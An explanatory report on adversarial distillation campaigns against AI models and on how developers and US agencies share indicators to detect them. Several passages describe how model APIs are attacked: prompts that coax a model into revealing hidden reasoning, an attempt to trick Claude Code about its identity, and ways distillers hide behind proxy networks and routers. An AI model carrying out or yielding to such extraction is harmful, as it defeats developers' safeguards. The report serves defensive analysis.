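# How AI developers and governments share information about campaigns to extract model capabilities

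## Extraction campaigns and what a single company can see

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models to get small, cheap ones that keep much of the original's skill. Distillation also works on a competitor's model if a company can send it enough questions, and since early 2025 US developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale through disguised accounts. An extraction campaign is a coordinated effort to distill a competitor's model through many accounts or access routes.

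The companies targeted by these campaigns compete with one another. Each has only part of the evidence, and the law limits what they may share. They have still begun to share information with one another and with US government agencies.

### How distillation works through an API

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a query, called a prompt, and gets text back. The trained model, probably a file of several terabytes, stays on the servers that run it.

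API access limits what a distiller can take. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who introduced "knowledge distillation" at Google in 2015, trained a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to the possible answers. An API does not give out those probabilities, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI noted in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. What people now call distillation is mostly using the teacher to generate training data. A company that wants its model to write better code sends the teacher thousands of coding tasks, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

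*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that a distiller can also use the teacher to clean up existing training data or grade the student's attempts at a problem. Distillers also seek the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Many developers hide this text to keep it from distillers, who then try to get the model to reveal it. They may ask for the reasoning along with the answer, give the model a draft chain of thought to critique, or have it grade an answer and explain its criteria in full.

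Those last three tricks come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief by the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety and security information. The brief counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when an open model's licence permits it. Some developers also sell it as a service, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers. Adversarial distillation uses the same technique on a model whose owner forbids it, usually through disguised access. The Forum acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

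Whether distillation is permitted depends first on the developer's terms of service. For years, these terms have prohibited customers from using outputs to build competing models. Lambert recalls that academics used to worry a lot about this prohibition, although no developer acted against the smaller model builders. CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly, as extraction to benefit a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. A sharing scheme that used this definition would not cover an American start-up that did the same thing.

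### The disclosures of February 2026

Three US developers published or sent out their findings within two weeks. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report carried by The News, says the memo described users of accounts associated with employees of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the R1 model, developing ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. According to the memo, they used third-party routers to mask where their queries came from and wrote code to collect outputs automatically. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

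Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day, describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning. The aim was apparently to copy that ability into languages other than English. Google said that its systems recognised the attack in real time. It named nobody, and described the actors behind such attempts as private companies and researchers around the world. Some later summaries wrongly say that all three developers accused Chinese firms.

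The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Published basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
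| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools; coding; data analysis; computer use; vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

MiniMax thus accounts for roughly four fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the best-known name, for about one per cent. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

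Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy networks, which are resellers or sets of accounts that pass on queries and hide the real customer. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* treats these as 20,000 of the 24,000 accounts, but Anthropic gives the network as an example and does not say that all of the network's accounts served the three campaigns.

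All of this comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published its conclusions but not its logs, so outsiders cannot check its attributions. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Still, Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which is better evidence than one company's word.

ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), summarising a September article in The Hacker News, gives a later figure of 151 million exchanges for a single operation that Anthropic tied to Alibaba. If that second-hand figure is right, this one campaign involved about nine times as many exchanges as Anthropic reported in total in February.

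### Why each company sees only a fragment

Anthropic illustrates its detection problem with a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its conclusions in real data. Any bank might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Because the evidence is in the combined requests, a careful distiller makes sure that nobody has all of them.

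The simplest way to hide a campaign is to access the model through several channels. A developer that serves a customer directly can see the prompts, the account and its payment details, the network address and the customer's behaviour over time. But the same model is often sold through cloud platforms. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS notes that Anthropic may then see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises its customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. That promise is a large part of what the cloud platforms sell, but it prevents the developer from seeing a campaign run against its own model through those platforms.

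Routers can make a campaign harder for a single company to detect. Services such as OpenRouter give application builders one connection to many companies' models, and builders use them mostly for price and reliability. A router can present its own credentials to the model's host, so a Chinese laboratory's query looks like any other query from OpenRouter. Routers also spread one customer's requests over several hosts. The company operating the router knows who the customer is but has no obligation to disclose it. If a distiller runs free routing software on its own machines instead, no third party holds the data linking its requests.

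Proxy networks are the hardest to see through because they sell concealment. They are an established trade in China, where people call them transfer stations. CNAS found resellers on the shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, and the largest seller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions. The networks hide a customer's identity behind bought accounts, its location behind servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and its pattern of use among other people's translation and coding requests. One operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. The host can still see the prompts, since the model can only answer them in readable form, even when it cannot connect them to any other evidence.

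Blocking accounts therefore has limited effect. Anthropic found that when it banned an account in one of these networks, another took its place. If a developer does shut a distiller out, the distiller may move to another developer's model. Anthropic later tightened its defences, and said that early evidence suggested a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvested. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which relays a report by The Information, DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's flagship model, whose defences were reportedly looser. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and neither the two laboratories nor OpenAI had confirmed it at the time. But such a move would be expected, because the laboratories want good training data and have no particular need to get it from Claude.

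If so, a developer that bans these accounts partly shifts the problem to another developer, which would benefit greatly from knowing what the first had learned about them.

### How much distillation contributes to a rival model

How much that knowledge is worth depends on how much harm the campaigns do, and here informed people disagree.

CNAS thinks the harm is large. It compares the February exchanges, which Lambert estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. It also argues that well-funded firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort without some benefit, and that China's industry for producing specialist training data is underdeveloped, so the firms must be getting the data elsewhere. US agencies go further in a joint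 advisory of September 2026, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

The token comparison is weaker than it looks. Lambert's range assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and referred to Moonshot and MiniMax. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, citing for comparison the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on.

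He doubts how much a laboratory can gain from a large volume of outputs. Researchers have repeatedly found that outputs from a stronger teacher model made the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a reward for solving them. The student has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, so Claude's answers cannot replace them. He concluded in Interconnects that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in the Chinese laboratories' abilities at this stage of training.

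The second point is open to dispute, because a teacher model can help with reinforcement learning by inventing problems or grading attempts, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that this fed a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He wrote his post in February, before Anthropic reported the far larger campaign attributed to Alibaba, so his judgement of the volumes may need revising even if his argument about reinforcement learning stands.

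Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said it lets them shorten or skip parts of the work but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Interconnected's blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the shortcut would set labs back temporarily, and that independent labs would suffer more than large technology companies with their own data.

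Nobody is likely to settle this soon. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need inputs that no outside analyst can get. Benchmark scores do not help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, a pattern that could result from distillation or from developers putting scarce resources into the skills that sell.

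The public evidence supports a real effect of unknown size, which is a reasonable basis only for countermeasures that take little money or effort. Toner prefers measures like sharing threat intelligence because they also help against other misuse, such as cyberattacks, and she warns that policies aimed only at distillation could do net harm. By that reasoning, sharing could be worthwhile even if Lambert is right about the models.

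### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities that need different rules. People often use "information sharing" loosely, to mean any time a company tells someone about a problem.

Information sharing is ongoing and usually voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments all contribute and receive information to help each other prepare. Anthropic does this when it passes technical traces of a campaign to other laboratories and cloud providers, and the Forum's members do it under the agreement they signed in March 2025. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a particular event has occurred. It typically goes one way, from company to authority, and usually happens because a law or an order requires it once the event crosses a defined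 threshold. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, which in an extraction campaign includes closing accounts and changing what the model reveals. The affected company does most of this itself, under time pressure.

OpenAI's February memo is better described as sharing than reporting, since it went to a committee of lawmakers and not to an authority with a reporting threshold. Much of what developers know about extraction campaigns would never reach such a threshold. A cluster of odd accounts that may or may not be related is a poor subject for a formal report, but another developer that has seen half of the same cluster would want to know about it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can itself trigger a duty to report.

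## What counts as an indicator of an extraction campaign

An indicator is an observable trace of a campaign, such as a network address, a payment detail or a pattern of prompts. Security teams have long exchanged indicators of hacking, many of which identify something harmful in itself, but extraction campaigns rarely leave such clear evidence.

The standard example from hacking is a file hash, a short string computed from a file's contents and in practice unique to that file. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* lists the hashes of five disk images that carry malicious software. A computer can check files against those hashes, and anyone who finds a match can delete the file without knowing who made it. The FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attached a downloadable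 list of indicators to *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, their October 2026 advisory on a hacking operation.

Every extraction method has benign uses, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so an extraction campaign has no equivalent of the malicious file. For example, a company testing its own customer-service bot may ask Claude to grade the bot's answers and explain the marks. The prompts in the campaign that Google described told Gemini to think in the user's language, which an honest user in Seoul might also want. Even evidence that somebody is building a training set is inconclusive, because companies and open-source groups often distill other AI systems in legitimate work, as CyberScoop noted in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

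A few prompts are almost incriminating on their own. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. But developers cannot count on finding such a prompt, and usually have to look at how thousands of ordinary requests relate to one another.

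### The kinds of information developers could share

The table lists six kinds of information, roughly in order of how useful they are to another developer looking for a campaign on its own platform. The order is based on judgement.

| Kind of information | Use to another developer | How easily a distiller can change it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of method | High | Hard | Low for customers, but it shows distillers what defenders know |
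| Prompt pattern | High | Fairly easy to reword | Low for a template, high for customers' actual prompts |
| Account and payment details | High if the same details appear at both companies | Takes some money and effort | Very high |
| Usage pattern | Moderate, since many legitimate customers match it | Takes more accounts or more time | Low in summary form |
| Network address | Low on its own | Easy | Moderate |
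| Attribution | Low for blocking, high for governments | Hard | High, since it accuses a named organisation |

A description of an extraction method contains no information about the developer's customers. Anthropic reported, for instance, that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Another developer can search its own traffic for prompts that use the same technique.

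Some extraction methods leave fewer signs for a developer to look for. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which the distiller sends the same prompts to the teacher and student models, then trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell their answers apart. The distiller then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The teacher's developer sees just a long list of questions, so knowing the method mostly helps a developer that already has another reason to be suspicious.

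Prompt patterns are more specific indicators. A developer can share the template behind a set of prompts, such as the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published, without sharing the prompts themselves. This is safer because proxy networks mix a distiller's requests with other people's, so a raw sample of the traffic could include an unrelated customer's contract or source code.

Account and payment details are the most useful indicators for linking separate accounts. In the DeepSeek traffic, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and took them as signs of load balancing, the practice of spreading work over many accounts so that no single one is overloaded. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade-press account of the September advisory, adds similar registration details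 and frequent switching between models to the list of indicators. A payment card is also one of the few indicators that might appear unchanged at two developers. But account and payment details identify people, many of whom may be innocent, and privacy law limits who may receive them.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. The first sign is relevant because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that corporate users can also have high throughput and concludes that volume alone cannot establish malice.

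When a request comes through a proxy, the developer sees the proxy's network address, not the sender's. Anthropic used correlations between addresses in its February attributions, so addresses can be useful in combination with other evidence. They work poorly as a blocklist because blocking a router's address also cuts off the router's other customers, and the agencies describe distillers whose systems switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one.

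Attribution, the finding that a particular organisation is behind a campaign, attracts press attention, but a developer can ban a cluster of accounts for breaking its terms without knowing who runs it. Governments need attribution to penalise someone or protest to them. It is also the easiest item on the list to get wrong. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI linked activity by more than 15,000 users to a campaign dating back to July 2026, but attributed only a core cluster to individuals linked to Moonshot. The remaining users might belong to the same operation or just be customers of the same reseller.

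Similar outputs do not prove attribution either, because two models may give similar answers if both trained on web pages full of a third model's text. Official attributions can also contain mistakes. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only in September 2025. This is probably an imprecise date rather than a false accusation, but a developer that receives an attribution should want the evidence along with the name. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day.

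### How long an indicator stays useful

All of these indicators lose value once a distiller learns that developers are looking for them, some much faster than others. The security researcher David Bianco described this general pattern in a 2013 blog post as the "pyramid of pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace.

File hashes are at the base of Bianco's pyramid because changing one byte of a file gives it a new hash. He added them in 2014, according to the security vendor SOCRadar. Network addresses come next, then domain names, then the traces an attacker leaves on networks and machines, then the attacker's tools. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's habitual way of working, are at the top. Each step up is harder for the attacker to change, according to Cisco. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from the company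 where Bianco then worked, adds that each step is also harder for the defender to identify and use. So the indicators that are easiest to share tend to expire first.

Some indicators of an extraction campaign are more durable than others. The exact text of a prompt is like a file hash, because changing one word defeats an exact match. Addresses and accounts are a little more durable. Anthropic reportedly often bans distillation accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, so a list of accounts sent to a competitor a week later is useless for blocking that campaign. The competitor may still be able to find a past campaign that it missed by searching its records for the same payment card.

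A distiller has less freedom higher up, because it needs many good answers about the skill it wants to copy. It can vary its wording, slow down or spread its requests over more accounts, but each of these takes time or money.

Copying the password database from a company's server is suspicious in itself, but a distiller's most durable behaviour is asking a great many hard questions about one subject, which very good customers also do. The most lasting indicators of extraction are therefore the worst at separating distillers from honest users, so developers also need identifiers that are short-lived and sensitive.

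Improved defences also change how useful an indicator is. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If these self-reported figures hold up in practice, OpenAI has less need to watch for the prompts used in these attacks, but the same prompts may still work on other developers' models. A developer could therefore lose interest in an indicator that is still useful to its competitors.

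Some ways of collecting model outputs leave none of these traces. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying third-party conversations as a hard-to-detect route. If a distiller buys chats that real customers held for their own reasons, every account is genuine and there is no coordinated traffic to find.

### MITRE ATLAS as a common vocabulary

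Developers need shared terms to describe extraction methods to one another. In cybersecurity, the usual tool for this is ATT&CK, a catalogue of standard names for hackers' techniques. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, produces ATT&CK. It created ATLAS as a counterpart for attacks on AI systems because older frameworks did not fully capture them.

Both catalogues distinguish tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining access, from techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory sorts the Chinese companies' behaviour into ATLAS categories, from acquiring resources to removing data. One entry is access to a model's API through fraudulent accounts. When a developer reports its findings in these terms, the recipient doesn't have to guess whether "reasoning extraction" at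 one company is the same as "chain-of-thought elicitation" at another.

ATLAS does not yet cover everything that matters here. The agencies list four techniques that it lacks:

- evading regional restrictions and subscription limits with pools of premium accounts;
- controlling requests to many models and providers from one central routing system;
- automatically stripping identifying metadata from requests;
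- choosing access routes systematically by quota and cost.

These omissions are unfortunate, since a central routing system that strips metadata is better evidence of a customer's intentions than any number of coding questions. MITRE could add the missing techniques, but companies could still differ on how much evidence they need before applying a shared name. One developer might report a technique after a hundred suspicious requests, and another only after a hundred thousand.

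A shared list of techniques is also not enough for two companies to establish that they have seen the same operation. MITRE ATT&CK describes this problem in ordinary hacking, where organisations give the same activity different names because they see it from different vantage points, and some activity never gets a name.

### What a second developer's agreement is worth

Sharing indicators can help developers find campaigns that a single developer would miss and avoid punishing the wrong people. Wrongful punishment is a serious problem even with a good detector, because distillers are rare among customers and many of those flagged may be innocent.

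Suppose that a developer has 1,000,000 accounts and that 2,000 of them belong to a campaign. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The detector would correctly flag 1,900 accounts and wrongly flag 9,980 of the 998,000 legitimate ones, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

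Now suppose that a second developer runs an equally good detector on the same customers, and that both must flag an account before either acts. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second also flags 95 per cent of the 1,900 accounts that the first flagged correctly, but only 1 per cent of the 9,980 that it flagged wrongly. About 95 per cent of the accounts flagged by both are therefore campaign accounts. However, requiring both flags raises the number of missed campaign accounts from 100 to 195.

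The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two detectors' errors are independent. Suppose that half of the wrongly flagged accounts belong to heavy legitimate users, such as a bank running a large automated job, and that both detectors flag them for the same reason. The second check would then wrongly flag all 4,990 of those accounts again, along with about 50 of the others.

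| Who must flag the account | Campaign accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1,900 | 9,980 | 16% |
| Two developers, with independent mistakes | 1,805 | about 100 | 95% |
| Two developers, with half the mistakes in common | 1,805 | about 5,040 | 26% |

So a second developer's agreement adds much less if it rests on the same kind of evidence. Two developers that both look for high volume will both flag the bank. Their agreement would help more if one had suspicious prompts and the other had a payment card already tied to a reseller. Anthropic did not say what kind of evidence its industry partners had when they corroborated some of its February attributions.

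The example also assumes that the developers can match every account at both companies. But many customers use only one of them, and a careful distiller registers with different details at each. If the companies could match only a quarter of the campaign accounts, the cross-check would confirm about 450 of the 2,000. Each developer would have to rely on its own detector for the rest.

Whether the errors matter depends on what a developer does with a flag. Investigating one takes some staff time. But the agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and SecureWorld reports that they advise against telling the account holder. In the single-developer case above, 84 per cent of the customers who received worse answers would be legitimate, and they would not know to complain. The agencies want developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators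 about such changes, but developers would first have to recognise which users they are.

Sharing can make matters worse if the recipient treats another company's flag as proof. If the flag is wrong, the recipient repeats the mistake, and the two developers appear to agree. A recipient should use a shared flag as a reason to look at its own evidence.

### Comparing accounts without revealing customer lists

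To get this kind of confirmation, two companies have to find out which accounts they have in common, but neither will want to give its customer list to a competitor.

The simplest solution is hashing, the same operation that produces fingerprints of malicious files. Each company hashes its customers' email addresses or card numbers, and they compare the results. If two hashes match, the companies have a customer in common. Nobody can reverse the calculation to get an address from a hash.

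A company that receives a hashed identifier can guess the original. There are only about 4.3 billion older-style (IPv4) internet addresses, so an ordinary computer can hash all of them and look for a match. Card numbers can be guessed in the same way. The first six digits of a 16-digit card number identify the issuer and the last is a checksum, so someone who knows the first six has only a billion combinations to try. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing, but both companies need the key, so each can still guess the identifiers of the other's customers.

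Private set intersection fixes this. It is a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the other items. One classic version works as follows:

1. The companies agree on a public function H that turns an identifier x into a large number H(x). Company A picks a secret number a, and company B picks a secret number b. They do all the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secrets from the results.
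2. A sends B the value H(x)^a for each of its identifiers. B raises each value to the power b and returns the results in the same order, so A now has H(x)^(ab).
3. B sends A the value H(y)^b for each of its own identifiers y, in random order. A raises these to the power a and gets H(y)^(ab).
4. A looks for equal values in the two lists. Since the order of the exponents makes no difference, an identifier that both companies hold gives the same number in each.

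A learns which of its identifiers B also has, and roughly how long B's list is. A cannot test guesses on its own, as it could with plain hashes, because checking each guess requires B's secret number. In the worked example with independent mistakes, each company would enter its 11,880 flagged accounts, and the comparison would reveal only the roughly 1,905 accounts that both had flagged.

The method does not stop a company from entering data it shouldn't. A could enter its entire customer list and learn which of its customers B had flagged. If B had entered its full list too, A would learn which customers they share, which would be useful for sales. The companies would need to agree on limits and probably have someone check that they are followed. Private set intersection in this form also finds only exact matches, so it works on a reused payment card but not on a reworded prompt or a newly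 bought account.

Anthropic's February post does not explain how recipients of its technical indicators compare them with their own records. It is unclear whether any developer uses private set intersection, or even hashing, to match accounts in extraction campaigns.

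## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Since March 2025, six large US companies have had a standing agreement, arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, on sharing information about threats to their AI models. At least some members now use the Forum to exchange information about extraction campaigns. The Forum's announcement of the agreement and its two later updates focus on other dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, and do not mention distillation. The Forum has published only summaries of the agreement, so outsiders have to infer how far it covers extraction.

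### What the members signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. From the start it had a mandate to create secure ways to share information about AI risks. Its first efforts were modest. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other member companies heard about them.

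The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum then spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed the result. It is voluntary, so no member has to disclose anything, and it covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data.
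- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who is behind them, how they get in, and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

According to the announcement, the sharing is narrow, limited to members, and intended to manage key risks to national security and public safety.

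### What a recipient may do with the information

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses of shared information. The Forum does not apply them to distillation, so the examples in the table's last column are only illustrations.

| Permitted use | What it covers | Possible use against an extraction campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection; indicators and profiles of attackers | Adding another developer's prompt template to a detector |
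| Safe development of models | Training that closes known safety gaps | Training a model not to reveal its hidden reasoning |
| Incident response | Planning countermeasures in advance | Preparing to close a whole network of accounts at once |
| Model evaluations | Safety and security tests | Trying a known extraction prompt on one's own model |
| Safeguards | Defences against known attack methods | Filtering out requests that use that prompt |
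| Safety research | Research on responsible development and independent testing | Studying which outputs pass on dangerous skills |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures | Deciding how much evidence a ban requires |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Looking for many accounts with one payment card |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in one's own systems | Checking for a flaw that distillers used elsewhere |

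The limits matter because some of this information has commercial value. Suppose Anthropic shared ten thousand hard coding problems that distillers had sent to Claude as prompts. Another member could improve its own model by training it on them. The agreement appears to forbid this, since it allows members to train models on shared information only for safety purposes. Members also could not use shared account details to look for new customers, or plan products around the skills that distillers most want to copy from a competitor's model.

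The list omits some obvious responses to a campaign. A recipient clearly may use a competitor's indicators to improve its own detector and then ban the accounts the detector finds. It is less clear that it may ban a customer only because a competitor named them. The list also doesn't include suing a distiller, accusing it in public or asking the government to impose sanctions. Because the agreement restricts sharing to members, a recipient would probably need the original company's consent before sharing anything with the FBI.

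A rule about purposes is hard to enforce, especially when the same action can serve more than one. A member that uses a shared indicator to block a distiller may prevent someone from building a dangerous model without safeguards, but it also protects its own sales. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It has not said who checks what recipients do with the information, or what happens to a member that misuses it.

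### Whether extraction campaigns fall within the agreement

Extraction campaigns fit the three categories fairly well. The "threats" category covers unauthorised access, so it applies when a company uses fraudulent accounts to reach a model that the developer doesn't sell in China.

The category that covers unauthorised access also includes manipulating a model, which reasonably describes tricking it into revealing its hidden reasoning. Many of those tricks would also count as vulnerabilities. Distillation may not count as unauthorised access if that means breaking in, because distillers mostly send queries through the same API as everyone else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, its September 2026 post on a campaign it partly attributed to people linked to Moonshot, stresses that the operators did not break its encryption or compromise a database.

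The agreement fits worst when a customer opens an account under its real name, pays its bills, asks ordinary questions and then trains a competing model on the answers. The customer's access was authorised, and only its later use of the answers broke the terms of service. If an American start-up did this, it is doubtful whether members could share information about it under the agreement.

The purpose requirement is harder to meet. The Frontier Model Forum treats adversarial distillation as a safety problem because the student model can learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, developed this argument before a House subcommittee in June. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) described two ways distillation could endanger American infrastructure. First, foreign rivals could use it to speed up their AI development, and state-linked hackers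 could then use the resulting models. Second, if a company releases a distilled model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without safeguards.

This argument works well for coding, the main target of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. It works less well for some other skills. A chatbot that copies Claude's customer-service skills, for example, does not threaten public safety. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek also sought data for legal work and creative writing, and that Alibaba sought customer-service dialogue and the creation of characters.

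One reply is OpenAI's argument that a model trained on many benign coding and defensive security answers may learn things that also help an attacker. To test part of this claim, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model. One learned from a teacher model's exact reasoning on programming and defensive security tasks, and the other from what a normal user sees, which includes only summaries of the reasoning.

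OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student model given the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it beat the other student model only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and did worse with less. The experiment measured what hidden reasoning adds to visible answers, so it is weak evidence that ordinary answers alone pass on much hacking skill.

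Another reply is that national security includes economic strength, but then the Forum could hardly call the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow". The agencies say that the campaigns threaten US technological leadership. On that view, copying any commercially useful skill would be a security matter, but so would almost any loss of business to a Chinese competitor.

A more practical argument is that members often cannot tell harmless from dangerous extraction when they need to act. The same proxy network may carry both coding requests and customer-service dialogue, and a developer that finds the network doesn't yet know how the customer will use the answers. Sharing information about the network would serve a security purpose even if half its traffic were harmless.

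The agreement therefore seems to cover most of the campaigns known so far, because they targeted coding, reasoning or tool use. A campaign that targeted only a harmless commercial skill would probably fit the agreement's definition of a threat but not its stated purpose. The full text may settle this with a definition the Forum has not published.

### How the cooperation against distillation became public

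Bloomberg reported on 6 April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes this to "people familiar with the matter". The fuller text in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort and referred to its February memo to Congress. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

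News of the cooperation came from a press report that one of the three companies confirmed in part. Some later accounts incorrectly describe it as a joint announcement. Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft* (2026), for instance, says that the three companies announced the cooperation on 6 and 7 April.

| Claim in the April report | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shares information on distillation through the Forum | OpenAI |
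| Anthropic and Google do so too | Unnamed people |
| Sharing remains limited because the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows | Unnamed people |
| US officials put the cost of unauthorised distillation at billions of dollars a year in lost profit | One unnamed person |

OpenAI's confirmation shows that at least one other member took part, since a company cannot exchange information alone. Anthropic is a likely candidate because it said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories. There is less public evidence of Google's participation. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft signed the same agreement, but the April report does not establish whether they contribute anything on distillation.

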